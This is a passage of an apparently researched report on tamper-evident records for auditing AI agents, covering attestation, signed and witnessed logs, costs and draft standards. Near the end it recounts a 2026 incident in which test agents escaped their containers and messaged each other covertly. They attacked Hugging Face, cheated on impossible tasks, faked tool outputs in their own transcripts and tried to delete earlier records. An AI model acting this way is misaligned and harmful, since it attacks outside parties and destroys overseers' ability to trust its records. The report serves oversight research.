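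One remedy is to prove where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only the particular processors on an approved list. Another is a sealed case. Petrie and Aarne argue that, for checking past conduct, the case only has to show that someone opened it, not destroy the keys. An auditor could seal the firm's own server in August and inspect the seal in October. The seal protects against physical tampering but not against the software flaws.

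### The firm's own server or a rented one

Cloud providers sell TEEs mainly as protection for customers against the provider. For the payment claim, the customer is the party under suspicion, which changes where attestation is most valuable.

A firm that owns the server has all the access these attacks require. It can open the case, install its own firmware and take as long as it likes. $1,000 worth of equipment won't deter a firm that wants to hide millions of dollars in payments, and the auditor would see valid reports throughout. Attestation still helps the firm against a remote intruder who replaces the harness. For an outsider who distrusts the firm, it only makes cheating somewhat harder technically.

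If the firm rents the machine from a cloud provider, it controls only the software inside its virtual machine. To forge a report, it would need a new flaw it could exploit from there, or help from someone at the provider. A large provider has little reason to risk its reputation for one customer's payment records. So attestation gives the auditor considerably stronger evidence when the machine belongs to a cloud provider independent of the firm.

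If the auditor already trusts the provider, the provider could certify which image it started, without a special processor. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which both of the AI prototypes used, come close to this because their attestation depends on Amazon's own system. This may well be enough for a dispute between the purchasing firm and its customers. A signature from a separate chip maker matters if the auditor also worries about the provider's staff, but the recent forgeries by malicious hosts show that it gives only limited protection against the provider.

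The advantage disappears if the operator and the provider are the same company, as when a cloud company runs its own purchasing agent. It also depends on the auditor knowing that the machine is in the cloud. A key stolen from one processor can be used to sign reports about software on any computer, so the auditor should confirm the location with the provider or use a service that checks it, rather than rely on the firm's invoice for a rented server.

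### Attesting the payment gateway

With a rented TEE, the firm could run the payment gateway itself without asking outsiders to take its word for what the gateway does. The gateway would contain the policy check and hold the only key that can authorise large payments:

1. At startup, the gateway creates a key pair and sends the bank an attestation report that includes the public key.
2. The bank compares the measurement with the build that the auditor approved, and registers the key for payments above $10,000.
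3. For each payment, the gateway runs the check, writes the verdict to its log, and waits for an outside party to confirm a checkpoint that covers it.
4. If the verdict is "allow", the gateway signs the payment order, and the bank pays.

A large payment that reaches the bank must now have gone through the approved program, which always runs the check first. The script with the $26,000 would fail because it has no key. The auditor gets evidence that each check came before its payment, and no contractor has to see the orders.

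The firm still controls the disk and the network around the TEE, so it could delete log entries or restart the gateway from an older copy. If the outside party is a witness, it will refuse the older copy's next checkpoint, and the next large payment won't go out.

The record is now complete only if there is no other way to move the money. The firm might have an account at a second bank, or an employee might approve transfers by hand on the first bank's website. The agent could also split payments to stay below the threshold, unless the smaller ones pass through the gateway too. Attestation can't reveal any of these routes, because they don't involve the attested machine.

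The bank must also be willing to read attestation reports. If it instead issues the firm an ordinary access key, the firm holds that key before putting it in the gateway and may keep a copy. The auditor would then have to compare the bank's statement with the gateway's log, which would reveal a payment made with the copied key only after the money had gone.

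## What each arrangement costs

The purchasing firm would spend more on staff time than on outside services in every arrangement except a dedicated HSM cluster. Signing its log costs about $2 a month in fees, but staff have to build the signing system, install updates, investigate alarms and answer the auditor's questions.

This section covers initial engineering work, delay to each action, storage, outside fees, and continuing work. Prices are US dollar list prices from October 2026, except where the source is older, and monthly figures assume 30 days. Nobody has measured the staff hours these arrangements take, so all the hours are estimates. The budget assumes that an hour costs the firm $100.

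### Delay and storage per call

The in-process check costs almost nothing to run. Microsoft charges nothing for its toolkit, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that 99% of policy checks take under 0.1 milliseconds. A million such checks a month would take less than two minutes of processor time. A rule that consults a language model is far slower. At one second per answer, a million calls would add 278 hours of waiting.

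Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much each layer of the Agent Flight Recorder adds to a log, using 10,000 synthetic events on one computer.

| What the recorder does | Median time per event | Time that 1% of events exceed | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 |
| Structured fields in a compact format | 6.0 µs | 10 µs | 476 |
| The same with a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 |
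| The same with Merkle batches of 100 | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Full system, with signed blockchain transactions | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The 48 microseconds is the full system's total time, although their abstract describes it as the time the system adds. The system adds about 27 microseconds to plain logging, or 27 seconds over the firm's million calls. When they replayed 38 events from a real coding agent, it added only 14 microseconds.

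Every hundredth event completes a batch and takes about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder builds a Merkle tree and signs a transaction. The median does not reflect this extra work. The firm's 10,000 batches a month would add about five minutes in total. Software can do this work in the background, so no payment has to wait for it.

The full system uses 240 more bytes per event than the plain log. The structured fields, such as the policy version and the source documents, take up 204 of them, and the hashes and batch records take up the other 36. Most of the extra storage holds detail that an investigator would want even without tamper protection.

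A year of 512-byte records comes to 6.1 GB. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* cites an AWS price of $0.115 per GB a month for database storage. At that price, storing the year's records costs $0.71 a month. Archive storage should be cheaper, so the estimates that use this rate are on the high side.

Adding identity checks causes little extra delay. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that all the identity, policy and signed-log checks on a request with one tool call take an average of 174 microseconds, most of it spent verifying signatures. A model call usually takes seconds, and the checks add only about 0.02% even to a one-second call. The timing comes from one laptop without heavy load, and a busy server might be slower.

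### Renting a key or an HSM cluster

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $1 a month for each key in its key service and $0.15 per 10,000 signatures with the elliptic-curve keys that suit a log. Its free allowance doesn't cover signing. The firm's cost depends on how often it signs:

- One checkpoint a minute needs 43,200 signatures a month and costs $1.65, including the key.
- A separate signature on each of 1,000,000 calls costs $16.

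An extra checkpoint for each of the 400 large payments adds less than a cent. The firm can therefore sign a checkpoint as soon as it has checked a large payment, instead of making the payment wait for the next minute's checkpoint.

Replacing the key is also cheap. A new key costs another $1 a month until the firm deletes the old one. Auditors can still check old signatures after that, because they need only the old public key. The main work is telling every auditor and witness about the new key, and the budget allows a few hours a year for this.

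A dedicated cluster costs much more. AWS charges by the hour for each HSM until the customer shuts it down, with no upfront fee. In its pricing example, two HSMs cost $1.60 each per hour, or $2,304 for the pair over 30 days. The second device lets the firm keep signing if the first one fails. A firm that bought its own devices would instead pay for the hardware, maintenance contracts and a secure place to keep them.

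AWS bills the cluster by the hour, so extra signatures add no charge until the devices reach capacity. The cluster becomes cheaper than the key service at about 154 million signatures a month. The firm would never reach that volume by signing one checkpoint a minute. If it signed every call separately, it would need more than 150 times its current traffic.

### Witness delays and timestamp fees

Existing witnesses are volunteers or test services, and the budget assumes they charge nothing. Joining them takes little work. Geomys tells log operators to apply for a place on shared public lists, and its witness picks up changes to them every 15 minutes. Relying on the witnesses may take more work, because Google's TrustFabric team warns that it may withdraw or reset its development witnesses, or change their keys, without notice. If that happens, somebody at the firm has to notice and find replacements.

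If the firm's insurer or a customer agrees to run a witness, the machine is a small expense. A machine with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory costs about $79 a month at the ordinary rates in Google Cloud's *Compute Engine pricing*, and a cheaper one would probably do. The budget excludes this cost because the insurer or customer pays it.

Waiting for witnesses adds seconds rather than milliseconds. Participants in *Witnessing for high-traffic log*, a Sigsum mailing list discussion, considered designs that delay a submission by about one second or about ten. One objected that ten seconds would break existing software that expects a faster answer. Either delay is acceptable for the firm's large payments, and lookups don't have to wait.

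Commercial timestamps are harder to price, because providers often sell them in packages. At the budget's assumed price of 10 cents each, one timestamp for every large payment costs $40 a month, while one for every minute would cost $4,320 a month. The cheaper plan loses little, because the witnesses still countersign a checkpoint each minute and record the time.

### What a transparency log costs to run

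Operators of Certificate Transparency logs have published their costs, which give an upper limit for a firm that keeps its own log. In *The Tuscolo Static CT log*, Valsorda (2025) puts the yearly cost of a log run by Geomys at £7,760 ($10,350). This covers £5,250 of hardware, spread over about three years, and £500 a month for hosting and support. The figure doesn't list his own working time separately.

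The log runs on a single oversized server, which receives every certificate from Let's Encrypt. It typically adds an entry to its tree in 41 milliseconds. Submissions can take longer because the log first collects entries for up to a second, but 99% finish within 1.04 seconds.

Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) agrees that one server can handle the computing and expects storage and bandwidth to be the main demands, although Let's Encrypt's logs may cost more than Valsorda's. Logs built to the older standard were far more expensive. MerkleMap quotes Let's Encrypt as saying that its older logs cost nearly seven figures a year, but argues that the database shouldn't have cost more than $100,000 to $200,000 on AWS. MerkleMap opposes the newer design and was disputing the cost argument for it.

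Staffing also differs between a public log and a private one. In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* (2025), Valsorda lists at least two people as a requirement to run a log. He also notes that the usual uptime target of 99% over three months allows almost 22 hours of downtime. A payment system that waited for a log with that target might stop for most of a day.

The purchasing firm doesn't need anything on this scale. Its log gets one entry every 2.6 seconds and serves a handful of readers, so it fits on a machine the firm already rents.

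The programming is also modest. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda adds a transparency log to an existing web service by changing about 250 lines of code. The whole addition, including privacy protection, takes under 500 lines. He creates at most one checkpoint a second to limit the load on witnesses. But Valsorda helped create the tools he used, and a developer who is new to them will probably take much longer, so the budget allows a week.

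### Fees for publishing on a blockchain

Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that publishing checkpoints for 100,000 events, at 100 events per checkpoint, would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Blockchains charge for computation in units called gas, and users pay for gas in gwei, each a billionth of one unit of Ethereum's currency, ether. The cost of one checkpoint is

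$$\text{cost} = G \times p \times 10^{-9} \times E,$$

where $G$ is the gas used, $p$ the gas price in gwei and $E$ the price of one ether in dollars.

The researchers measured an average $G$ of 91,800 over 100 transactions on a test network. They assumed a gas price of 30 gwei on Ethereum and 0.01 gwei on the secondary network, and an ether price of $2,500. At those prices, each checkpoint costs $6.885 on Ethereum or $0.0023 on the secondary network.

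Ethereum comes out 3,000 times as expensive because the calculation assumes a gas price of 30 gwei there and 0.01 gwei on the other network. Fees on both networks change constantly, and Bindschaedler and colleagues call their dollar figures illustrative.

| How often the firm publishes | Checkpoints a month | Secondary network | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 720 | $1.65 | $4,957 |
| Every 100 calls | 10,000 | $23 | $68,850 |
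| Every minute | 43,200 | $99 | $297,432 |

Even hourly publication on Ethereum costs more than twice as much as two dedicated HSMs. The secondary network is affordable at any of these intervals. If its gas price rose tenfold, a checkpoint every minute would cost about $990 a month, so the firm should set a spending limit and decide in advance what to do when it reaches that limit.

### Storing and checking a second record

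An independent recorder keeps copies of whole prompts and replies, which are far larger than 512-byte log entries. If each of the firm's calls produces 20 kB of records, roughly the size of a 4,000-token prompt with a short reply, its calls produce 20 GB a month.

The ledger that Dai and colleagues built took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. Two of the coding harnesses rewrite their whole record file at every step, and the ledger kept every version. Without the duplicates, the ratio would have been 1.08. A harness that writes each event once would avoid this duplication. For the purchasing firm, a year's ledger would take up 667 GB and cost $77 a month to store at the higher ratio, or 259 GB and $30 a month at the lower one. Both ratios come from short coding tasks.

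The recorder also needs its own machines. Two small ones, each with two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, cost about $186 a month at Google Cloud's ordinary rates. All model traffic passes through the recorder, so the second machine keeps the agent working if the first fails.

The recorder needs only a few hundred lines of code, but learning which mismatches are harmless takes longer. Dai and colleagues' early rules wrongly flagged 37 of 115 genuine records. At that rate, the 400 runs behind the large payments would produce about 129 false alarms in the first month. Investigating them at 15 minutes each would take about 32 hours, although a few new exemptions should remove most of these alarms.

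False alarms could easily become the largest cost. The later tests couldn't rule out a false alarm rate of 2%. At that rate, comparing every run in the month would lead to 600 hours of investigation, at a cost of $60,000. Comparing only the runs behind the 400 large payments would lead to two hours, at a cost of $200. The firm should therefore start with those payments, and extend the comparison to other calls only once it knows its own false alarm rate.

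### Confidential virtual machines

Cloud providers charge slightly more for a machine with encrypted memory. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge for AMD SEV of $0.005479 per virtual processor per hour and $0.0007342 per gibibyte of memory per hour. Two machines for the payment gateway, the same size as the recorder's, would cost $186 a month without the surcharge and about $211 with it.

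The $211 figure is an estimate, because the ordinary price is for a slightly different machine type from those with SEV. The gateway would need SEV-SNP, the newer version with processor-signed reports. An older copy of Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists SEV-SNP at $2.008 per virtual processor a month, about half the SEV rate, so the estimate is probably a little too high.

The slowdown from using a TEE hardly matters for a payment gateway. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran language models in TEEs on Intel processors and found that throughput fell by less than 10% and latency rose by less than 20%. With the same slowdown, a policy check that takes 0.1 milliseconds would take less than 0.12 milliseconds.

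Updates take more work than running the machine. In April 2026 Google Cloud's *Release notes* announced that a vulnerability affecting SEV-SNP machines had been fixed. After each such notice, the firm must check whether its machines run the fixed version. After each of its own updates, it must have the auditor approve the new hash and register a new key with the bank. The budget allows 16 hours a month for all this.

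### Confidential GPUs

To run an open model itself and have attestation cover it, the firm would need confidential GPUs. Measurements of how much these GPUs slow a model vary widely.

Chrapek and Copik found that confidential mode reduced the throughput of NVIDIA's H100 by 4% to 8%, and that the penalty shrank with larger inputs and with more requests processed together. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the newer H200.

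In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's Anonym found a larger penalty on a rented Google Cloud machine. The first word of an answer took 21.8% longer to appear with a model of 7 billion parameters and 27.8% longer with one of 30 billion. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of the confidential machine's speed, which equal losses of 15.0% and 17.5% as a share of normal speed.

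The larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, instead of 40. A firm that tests only under light load could therefore rent too few machines. Wang and colleagues recommend 15% to 25% spare capacity as a starting point. Their delay figures are somewhat erratic. At two load levels, the smaller model produced its first word about a fifth sooner in confidential mode, although its throughput was still lower.

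*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. It compares the same NVIDIA B200 machine with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode slowed responses to requests by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with standard software, and it slowed training a model on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%.

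In confidential mode, the processor encrypts each command it sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. A model may need well over a hundred commands for each word. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.41 times as long as without encryption. When the software recorded the whole sequence once and then started it with a single command, the step took 1.04 times as long.

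Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they didn't measure attestation or start-up. Untuned software might account for much of the penalty that Wang and colleagues found, but the two studies used different GPUs, models and software, so nobody has confirmed this. For every ten ordinary GPUs, a firm would need about two more on the Mozilla figures, or less than half of one on the vendor's best figures.

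### A monthly budget

The budget covers six arrangements:

- *In-process check only* means the policy engine and a plain log.
- *Signed log* adds a hash chain and one checkpoint a minute with a rented key, which protects against later changes as "Signed and hash-chained logs" describes.
- *Timestamps and witnesses* adds volunteer witnesses and a commercial timestamp for each large payment, so that the firm can't rewrite its own log unnoticed. "Timestamps, public logs and witnesses outside the operator" covers the limits of this.
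- *Independent recorder* adds a second record of the agent's traffic to the witnessed log, to expose omissions and false entries, as in "Records written by a second party".
- *Confidential virtual machine* adds an attested payment gateway to the witnessed log instead of a recorder, to show which check ran, as in "Remote attestation of the software that ran".
- *Dedicated HSM cluster* is the signed log with two HSMs in place of the rented key, which mainly makes the firm less dependent on a shared key service.

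The fees are based on the prices above and assume that the firm keeps a year of records. The last column also spreads the cost of the set-up work over three years and is rounded to the nearest $100.

| Arrangement | Set-up (estimate) | Work per month (estimate) | Fees per month | Total per month (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-process check only | 5 days | 4 hours | under $1 | $500 |
| Signed log | 10 days | 6 hours | $2 | $800 |
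| Timestamps and witnesses | 15 days | 8 hours | $42 | $1,200 |
| Independent recorder | 30 days | 18 hours | $306 | $2,800 |
| Confidential virtual machine | 35 days | 24 hours | $253 | $3,400 |
| Dedicated HSM cluster | 20 days | 14 hours | $2,305 | $4,100 |

The working days are rough guesses based partly on published code sizes, such as 250 lines for Valsorda's log and 1,500 for the Agent Flight Recorder's prototype. Code that handles payments needs more testing than a prototype, so the estimates allow far more time than typing those lines would take.

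Timestamps and witnesses cost about $660 a month more than the in-process check alone, or $1.66 for each large payment. The confidential machine costs about $7.30 more per large payment. Each large payment is above $10,000, so even $7.30 is less than 0.1% of it.

The order of the last two rows depends on wages. The confidential machine needs more staff time and the HSM cluster has higher fees, so the cluster becomes cheaper if an hour of staff time costs more than about $154. The first three rows stay in the same order at any wage, because each adds work and fees to the one before.

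The table leaves out several costs that depend on other companies. An outside contractor would add a profit margin for running the recorder, and the auditor would charge for reading the gateway's code. The bank has to build support for attestation reports. If it billed the firm for 20 days of that work at the same hourly rate, the confidential machine would cost about $440 more a month over three years. A bank with no other customer for the feature might refuse to build it at any price the firm could justify.

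### A thousand times the volume

At 1,000 times the volume, the firm's agents would make a billion calls a month, about 386 a second, and 400,000 large payments. The table shows the fees at both volumes, excluding staff time. It assumes that the recorder needs four times as much computing and that the firm buys at most one timestamp a minute.

| Arrangement | Fees at 1 million calls | Fees at 1 billion calls (estimate) | What grows most |
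|---|---|---|---|
| In-process check only | under $1 | $380 | storage |
| Signed log | $2 | $710 | storage |
| Timestamps and witnesses | $42 | $5,030 | timestamps |
| Independent recorder | $306 | $82,500 | ledger storage |
| Confidential virtual machine | $253 | $5,240 | timestamps |
| Dedicated HSM cluster | $2,305 | $3,010 | storage |

Signing still costs $1.65 a month, because the firm signs one checkpoint a minute however many entries the log has gained. If it signed every call separately, the bill would rise from $16 to about $15,000. The HSM cluster would then be cheaper, if its two devices could produce 386 signatures a second.

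The cost of publishing on the secondary blockchain follows the same pattern. Publishing a checkpoint for every 100 calls would cost about $23,000 a month instead of $23, while publishing one every minute would still cost $99.

The timestamp bill stops growing at $4,320, when every minute contains a large payment. The confidential gateway has to process one large payment about every 6.5 seconds, which the original two machines should handle easily.

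Full ledgers grow in proportion to the traffic, and storing them would cost about $77,000 a month. Removing the duplicate copies would reduce this to about $30,000. The firm could save more by keeping the ledger only for runs that include a large payment, and deleting the rest after checking the payments recorded there against the bank's statement. If each run with a large payment has eight calls, storage would fall to about $250 a month, even with the duplicates.

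Most staff time doesn't grow with volume, since a software update takes as long for a billion calls as for a million, but time spent on false alarms can. At a rate of 2%, the runs behind 400,000 payments would produce 8,000 false alarms a month, and investigating them one by one would take 2,000 hours and cost $200,000. In practice, the firm would sort the alarms by cause and write an exemption for each harmless cause, so the work should grow with the number of different faults rather than the number of payments. The auditor should review these exemptions, because false entries from a dishonest harness could be hidden under them.

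### Comparisons that nobody has run

No published study runs all of these arrangements on the same agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the cost of publishing on a blockchain but gave only verbal ratings for the alternatives. They rate the cost per event as negligible for signed digests, low for transparency logs and timestamping authorities, and medium for blockchains. They also concede that a log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler if the parties agree on an auditor beforehand, as the purchasing firm and its customers can.

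*Agent-OSI* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that trade services, likewise compares TEEs, zero-knowledge proofs and signed logs qualitatively. It rates overhead as negligible for signed logs and low for TEEs, while proofs take orders of magnitude longer than the computation they cover.

The nearest thing to a direct comparison is *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which sets full zero-knowledge proofs beside TEEs and a cheaper mixed method. In the mixed method, a fraction $\alpha$ of a model's answers carries a full proof, and a hash chain covers the others so that an auditor can check some of them later. The average time per answer is

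$$\alpha P + (1-\alpha) Q,$$

where $P$ is the time to produce a proof and $Q$ the time for an ordinary answer. If the purchasing firm proved only the 400 calls behind its large payments, $\alpha$ would be 0.0004. With Sable's 92.5 seconds per proof, proving would add an average of 37 milliseconds per call, although each of the 400 would still take a minute and a half.

Even this comparison combines results from different machines. The paper measured its own proofs, which took less than a second for small models that work on tabular data. Its figures for TEEs, 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal running time, come from other papers and concern two older image-recognition networks. They are of little use for estimating the slowdown for a payment gateway or a current language model.

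A fair test would run one purchasing agent under each arrangement for the same month and record staff hours and delays. Staff hours matter more because they make up most of the cost in five of the six arrangements.

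## What laws, auditors and laboratories ask for today

A plain log that the operator can rewrite would probably satisfy Article 12 of the EU AI Act. The article requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, but it doesn't mention tamper evidence, an outside witness, a second record or attestation.

As Zhao and colleagues report, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that pays suppliers probably falls into neither group, so the purchasing firm may never have to comply with Article 12.

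### The draft logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. The European draft on logging is prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the standards body CEN. On 28 May 2026 CEN opened it for enquiry, the stage when national bodies can comment, and it plans to publish the standard in May 2027. The draft isn't yet a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't let a company presume it meets the matching parts of the Act.

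The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. It had just reached its final draft when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) compared the two standards on 5 June. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* then listed ISO/IEC 24970 as in the last production steps, which take up to seven weeks. The European edition should follow in June 2027, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

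The European draft covers terminology, requirements and guidance for logging. The ISO standard covers logging capabilities and an information model, for use alongside a risk management system. Neither scope statement mentions any of the four stronger forms of evidence, but both are short, and the detailed clauses may well require some protection for the log. If CEN keeps to its plan, companies with Annex III systems will have about six months between the final European text and their deadline.

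### Internet drafts and auditing standards

The internet drafts are stricter. As of September 2026, an IETF working group's draft on agent identity, known as AIMS, required audit records to be tamper-evident. Zhao and colleagues point out that a requirement in such a draft binds only those who choose to implement it.

They also find that the seven fields AIMS requires as a minimum include the action the agent requested, but not the details that determine its effect. A conforming entry could record that the purchasing agent asked for a payment and leave out the payee and the amount. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, asks for such details. AIMS also leaves the policy to each operator.

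Emirdag's SCITT profile for agents comes closest to requiring an outside witness. Its evidence custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. However, only the operator's own software captures each action, so there is no second record, and the profile doesn't prescribe which software to use. Emirdag maps the profile to Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act and to several sets of financial rules, but neither article requires a custodian. The draft expires on 15 October 2026 unless someone renews it.

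Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, covers how to document datasets and models (AI 300-1). It leaves whole systems, which would include a payment check, to future work, so it doesn't yet address the firm's problem.

Zhao and colleagues borrow from two older auditing standards. An auditor considering an engagement under ISAE 3000 asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. ISA 315 separates completeness from *occurrence*, meaning that recorded events really happened. Neither standard was written for agents, but an auditor who took them seriously would ask the firm for something like the bank's statement before accepting the job, which is more than Article 12 requires.

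### What the Hugging Face reviewers received

The best recent example of outsiders judging agents from records comes from an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

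Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), which counts as one review, although two organisations took part. OpenAI published its own account the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The reviewers did not see that account beforehand and did not check its claims.

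| Evidence | Who produced it | How the reviewers got it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.2 million message-board entries | the agents, in a software repository that OpenAI ran | OpenAI copied the repository on 20 July | agents had administrator access by 19 July and might have edited entries |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI's systems | OpenAI selected them by searching for keywords | most lack a little activity, and at least 96 contain faked tool calls |
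| Times of individual actions | the reviewers, from clock readings in the transcripts | OpenAI supplied 20 exact times as a check | some estimates may be hours off |
| Explanations of the data | nine OpenAI researchers | interviews | the reviewers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves |

All of this came through the company under review. The reviewers also relied on timelines published by Hugging Face and OpenAI for technical details of the break-in. They confirmed from the transcripts that the agents lost access on 13 July, as Hugging Face had reported.

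### Measuring what was missing

During their first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they randomly chose 100 messages from the message board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the reviewers could find the author of only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

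Before that, the reviewers had let OpenAI choose between supplying broader data and having them publish with a clear warning about gaps. OpenAI chose the warning because reconstructing the full data would have taken much longer. After the second round of tests, OpenAI invited the reviewers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The transcripts were chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

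The reviewers then drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more they found the likely author but not the action. Brömme's completeness ratio, $C$, is therefore 0.93, where the expected events come from the board and the matches from the transcripts. With a sample of 100, the true figure could be from about 0.86 to 0.97.

The board became a second record by chance. The agents wrote messages by creating folders in the repository, and those folders survived. Without them, the reviewers would have had much less evidence that the first set of transcripts held only a minority of the activity. The ratio covers only this board. Agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, including through Hugging Face datasets, and the reviewers believe this was a small share of their communication but can't prove it.

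All messages on an earlier board were lost on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the repository containing them because of a security problem. The reviewers saw one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. They noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts, but also relied on OpenAI's assurance that there was none. METR writes that OpenAI "attested" to these points, which here means a statement by the company rather than a report signed by a processor.

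### Agents that faked their own transcripts

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag, though OpenAI had set up no such scorer. At least 20% of the agents in the reviewers' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the record. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give logs more weight, because an agent has a reason to falsify a log once it expects a decision to depend on it.

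Some succeeded on a small scale. They broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carries out tool calls, so an agent could appear to run one command while running another. In one transcript, the agent runs a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

About 7% of the transcripts contain fakes of this kind. All the fakes the reviewers found were obvious tests, and the transcripts show the preparations for them. However, the search software missed at least one known fake, and subtler ones would be harder to find.

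A signed log would have included the fake output and signed it along with everything else. Exposing the fake requires a recorder that the agent can't reach even after escaping its container. The company receiving the traffic could serve as that recorder.

Several agents aimed to delete earlier parts of their transcripts. The reviewers found no case where this had worked by 13 July, but agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure over the following six days, so the reviewers couldn't rule out that an agent had succeeded after that date. If an outsider had held a checkpoint containing a hash of the transcripts from 13 July, the reviewers could have tested whether anyone changed them afterwards.

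Most transcripts were extremely long, so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. The reviewers caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no deliberate deception, but couldn't rule it out.

They also couldn't run the model behind the other 95% or so, an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR considers such access necessary for a thorough investigation, along with complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to search training data. The reviewers got the interviews and, by the third visit, nearly complete transcripts.

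### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Laboratories have since promised outsiders a more permanent role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

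Embedded evaluators could still end up relying on records that the company wrote, stored and selected, as the July reviewers did, because working inside the company doesn't change who writes the log. But if they arrive before an incident, they can arrange for better records. They could hash the transcript store every few minutes and store the hashes elsewhere, keep a list of every run the company starts, and copy a compromised server before anyone replaces it. The hashes would cost almost nothing. In July, the list would have shown how many transcripts existed before OpenAI selected any.

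An external auditor who comes once a year would have to rely on somebody having done this already.

### Signed tool calls that outsiders can't check

Some model providers already sign part of their models' output. Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy of governance mechanisms rates signed tool calls and agent traces "currently deployable", the highest of its four grades. Two of the four vendors it examines have such a feature.

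Anthropic signs the blocks of reasoning that its models produce before they answer. When the harness sends a block back with its next request, Anthropic's servers can confirm that Claude wrote it. Google similarly signs both the reasoning and the tool calls of its Gemini 3 models. Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks that a tool call has the right structure but doesn't sign it, and Amazon logs calls without signing each one.

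On this evidence, only Google signs the tool calls, so the top grade is generous for a mechanism with that name. A second rater, who independently graded seven of the twenty mechanisms, graded it one step lower.

A mechanism also counts as deployable if its technical basis is in commercial use, whether or not the whole mechanism would satisfy an auditor or regulator. Today's signatures assure the provider that nobody altered its output between two requests. Ansari finds that nobody has deployed a stronger form, which would let a third party verify where a call came from. A related mechanism, a certificate that ties each answer to its input, the model's weights and the secure hardware that ran the model, is graded as roughly five to ten years away.

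In the purchasing firm's case, Google's signature would reveal whether the harness had altered the model's $48,000 payment request before sending it back. The harness could still pay a different amount or record a different one in its log. The auditor would also need Google's help to check the signature.

### Whether the law should require more

The case for a mandate starts with the weaknesses of voluntary evidence. Emirdag argues that logs under an operator's control can't withstand scrutiny from courts and insurers. Operators with something to hide are also the least likely to hire a witness voluntarily.

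The July review adds a subtler reason. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, could redact non-public information, and limited how many passages of raw reasoning the reviewers could print. The reviewers say they note every important redaction, and they praise OpenAI's openness. But METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. A reviewer with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

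Opponents can point out that the formats are unfinished. AIMS is at its first working-group version, TRACE is still a draft, and Emirdag plans to replace some of his field labels in the next revision. His design also requires an operator to finish and sign each record in a chain before producing the next, which is awkward for agents that work in parallel. A law that named one of these formats now could oblige companies to keep using it after its designers had replaced it.

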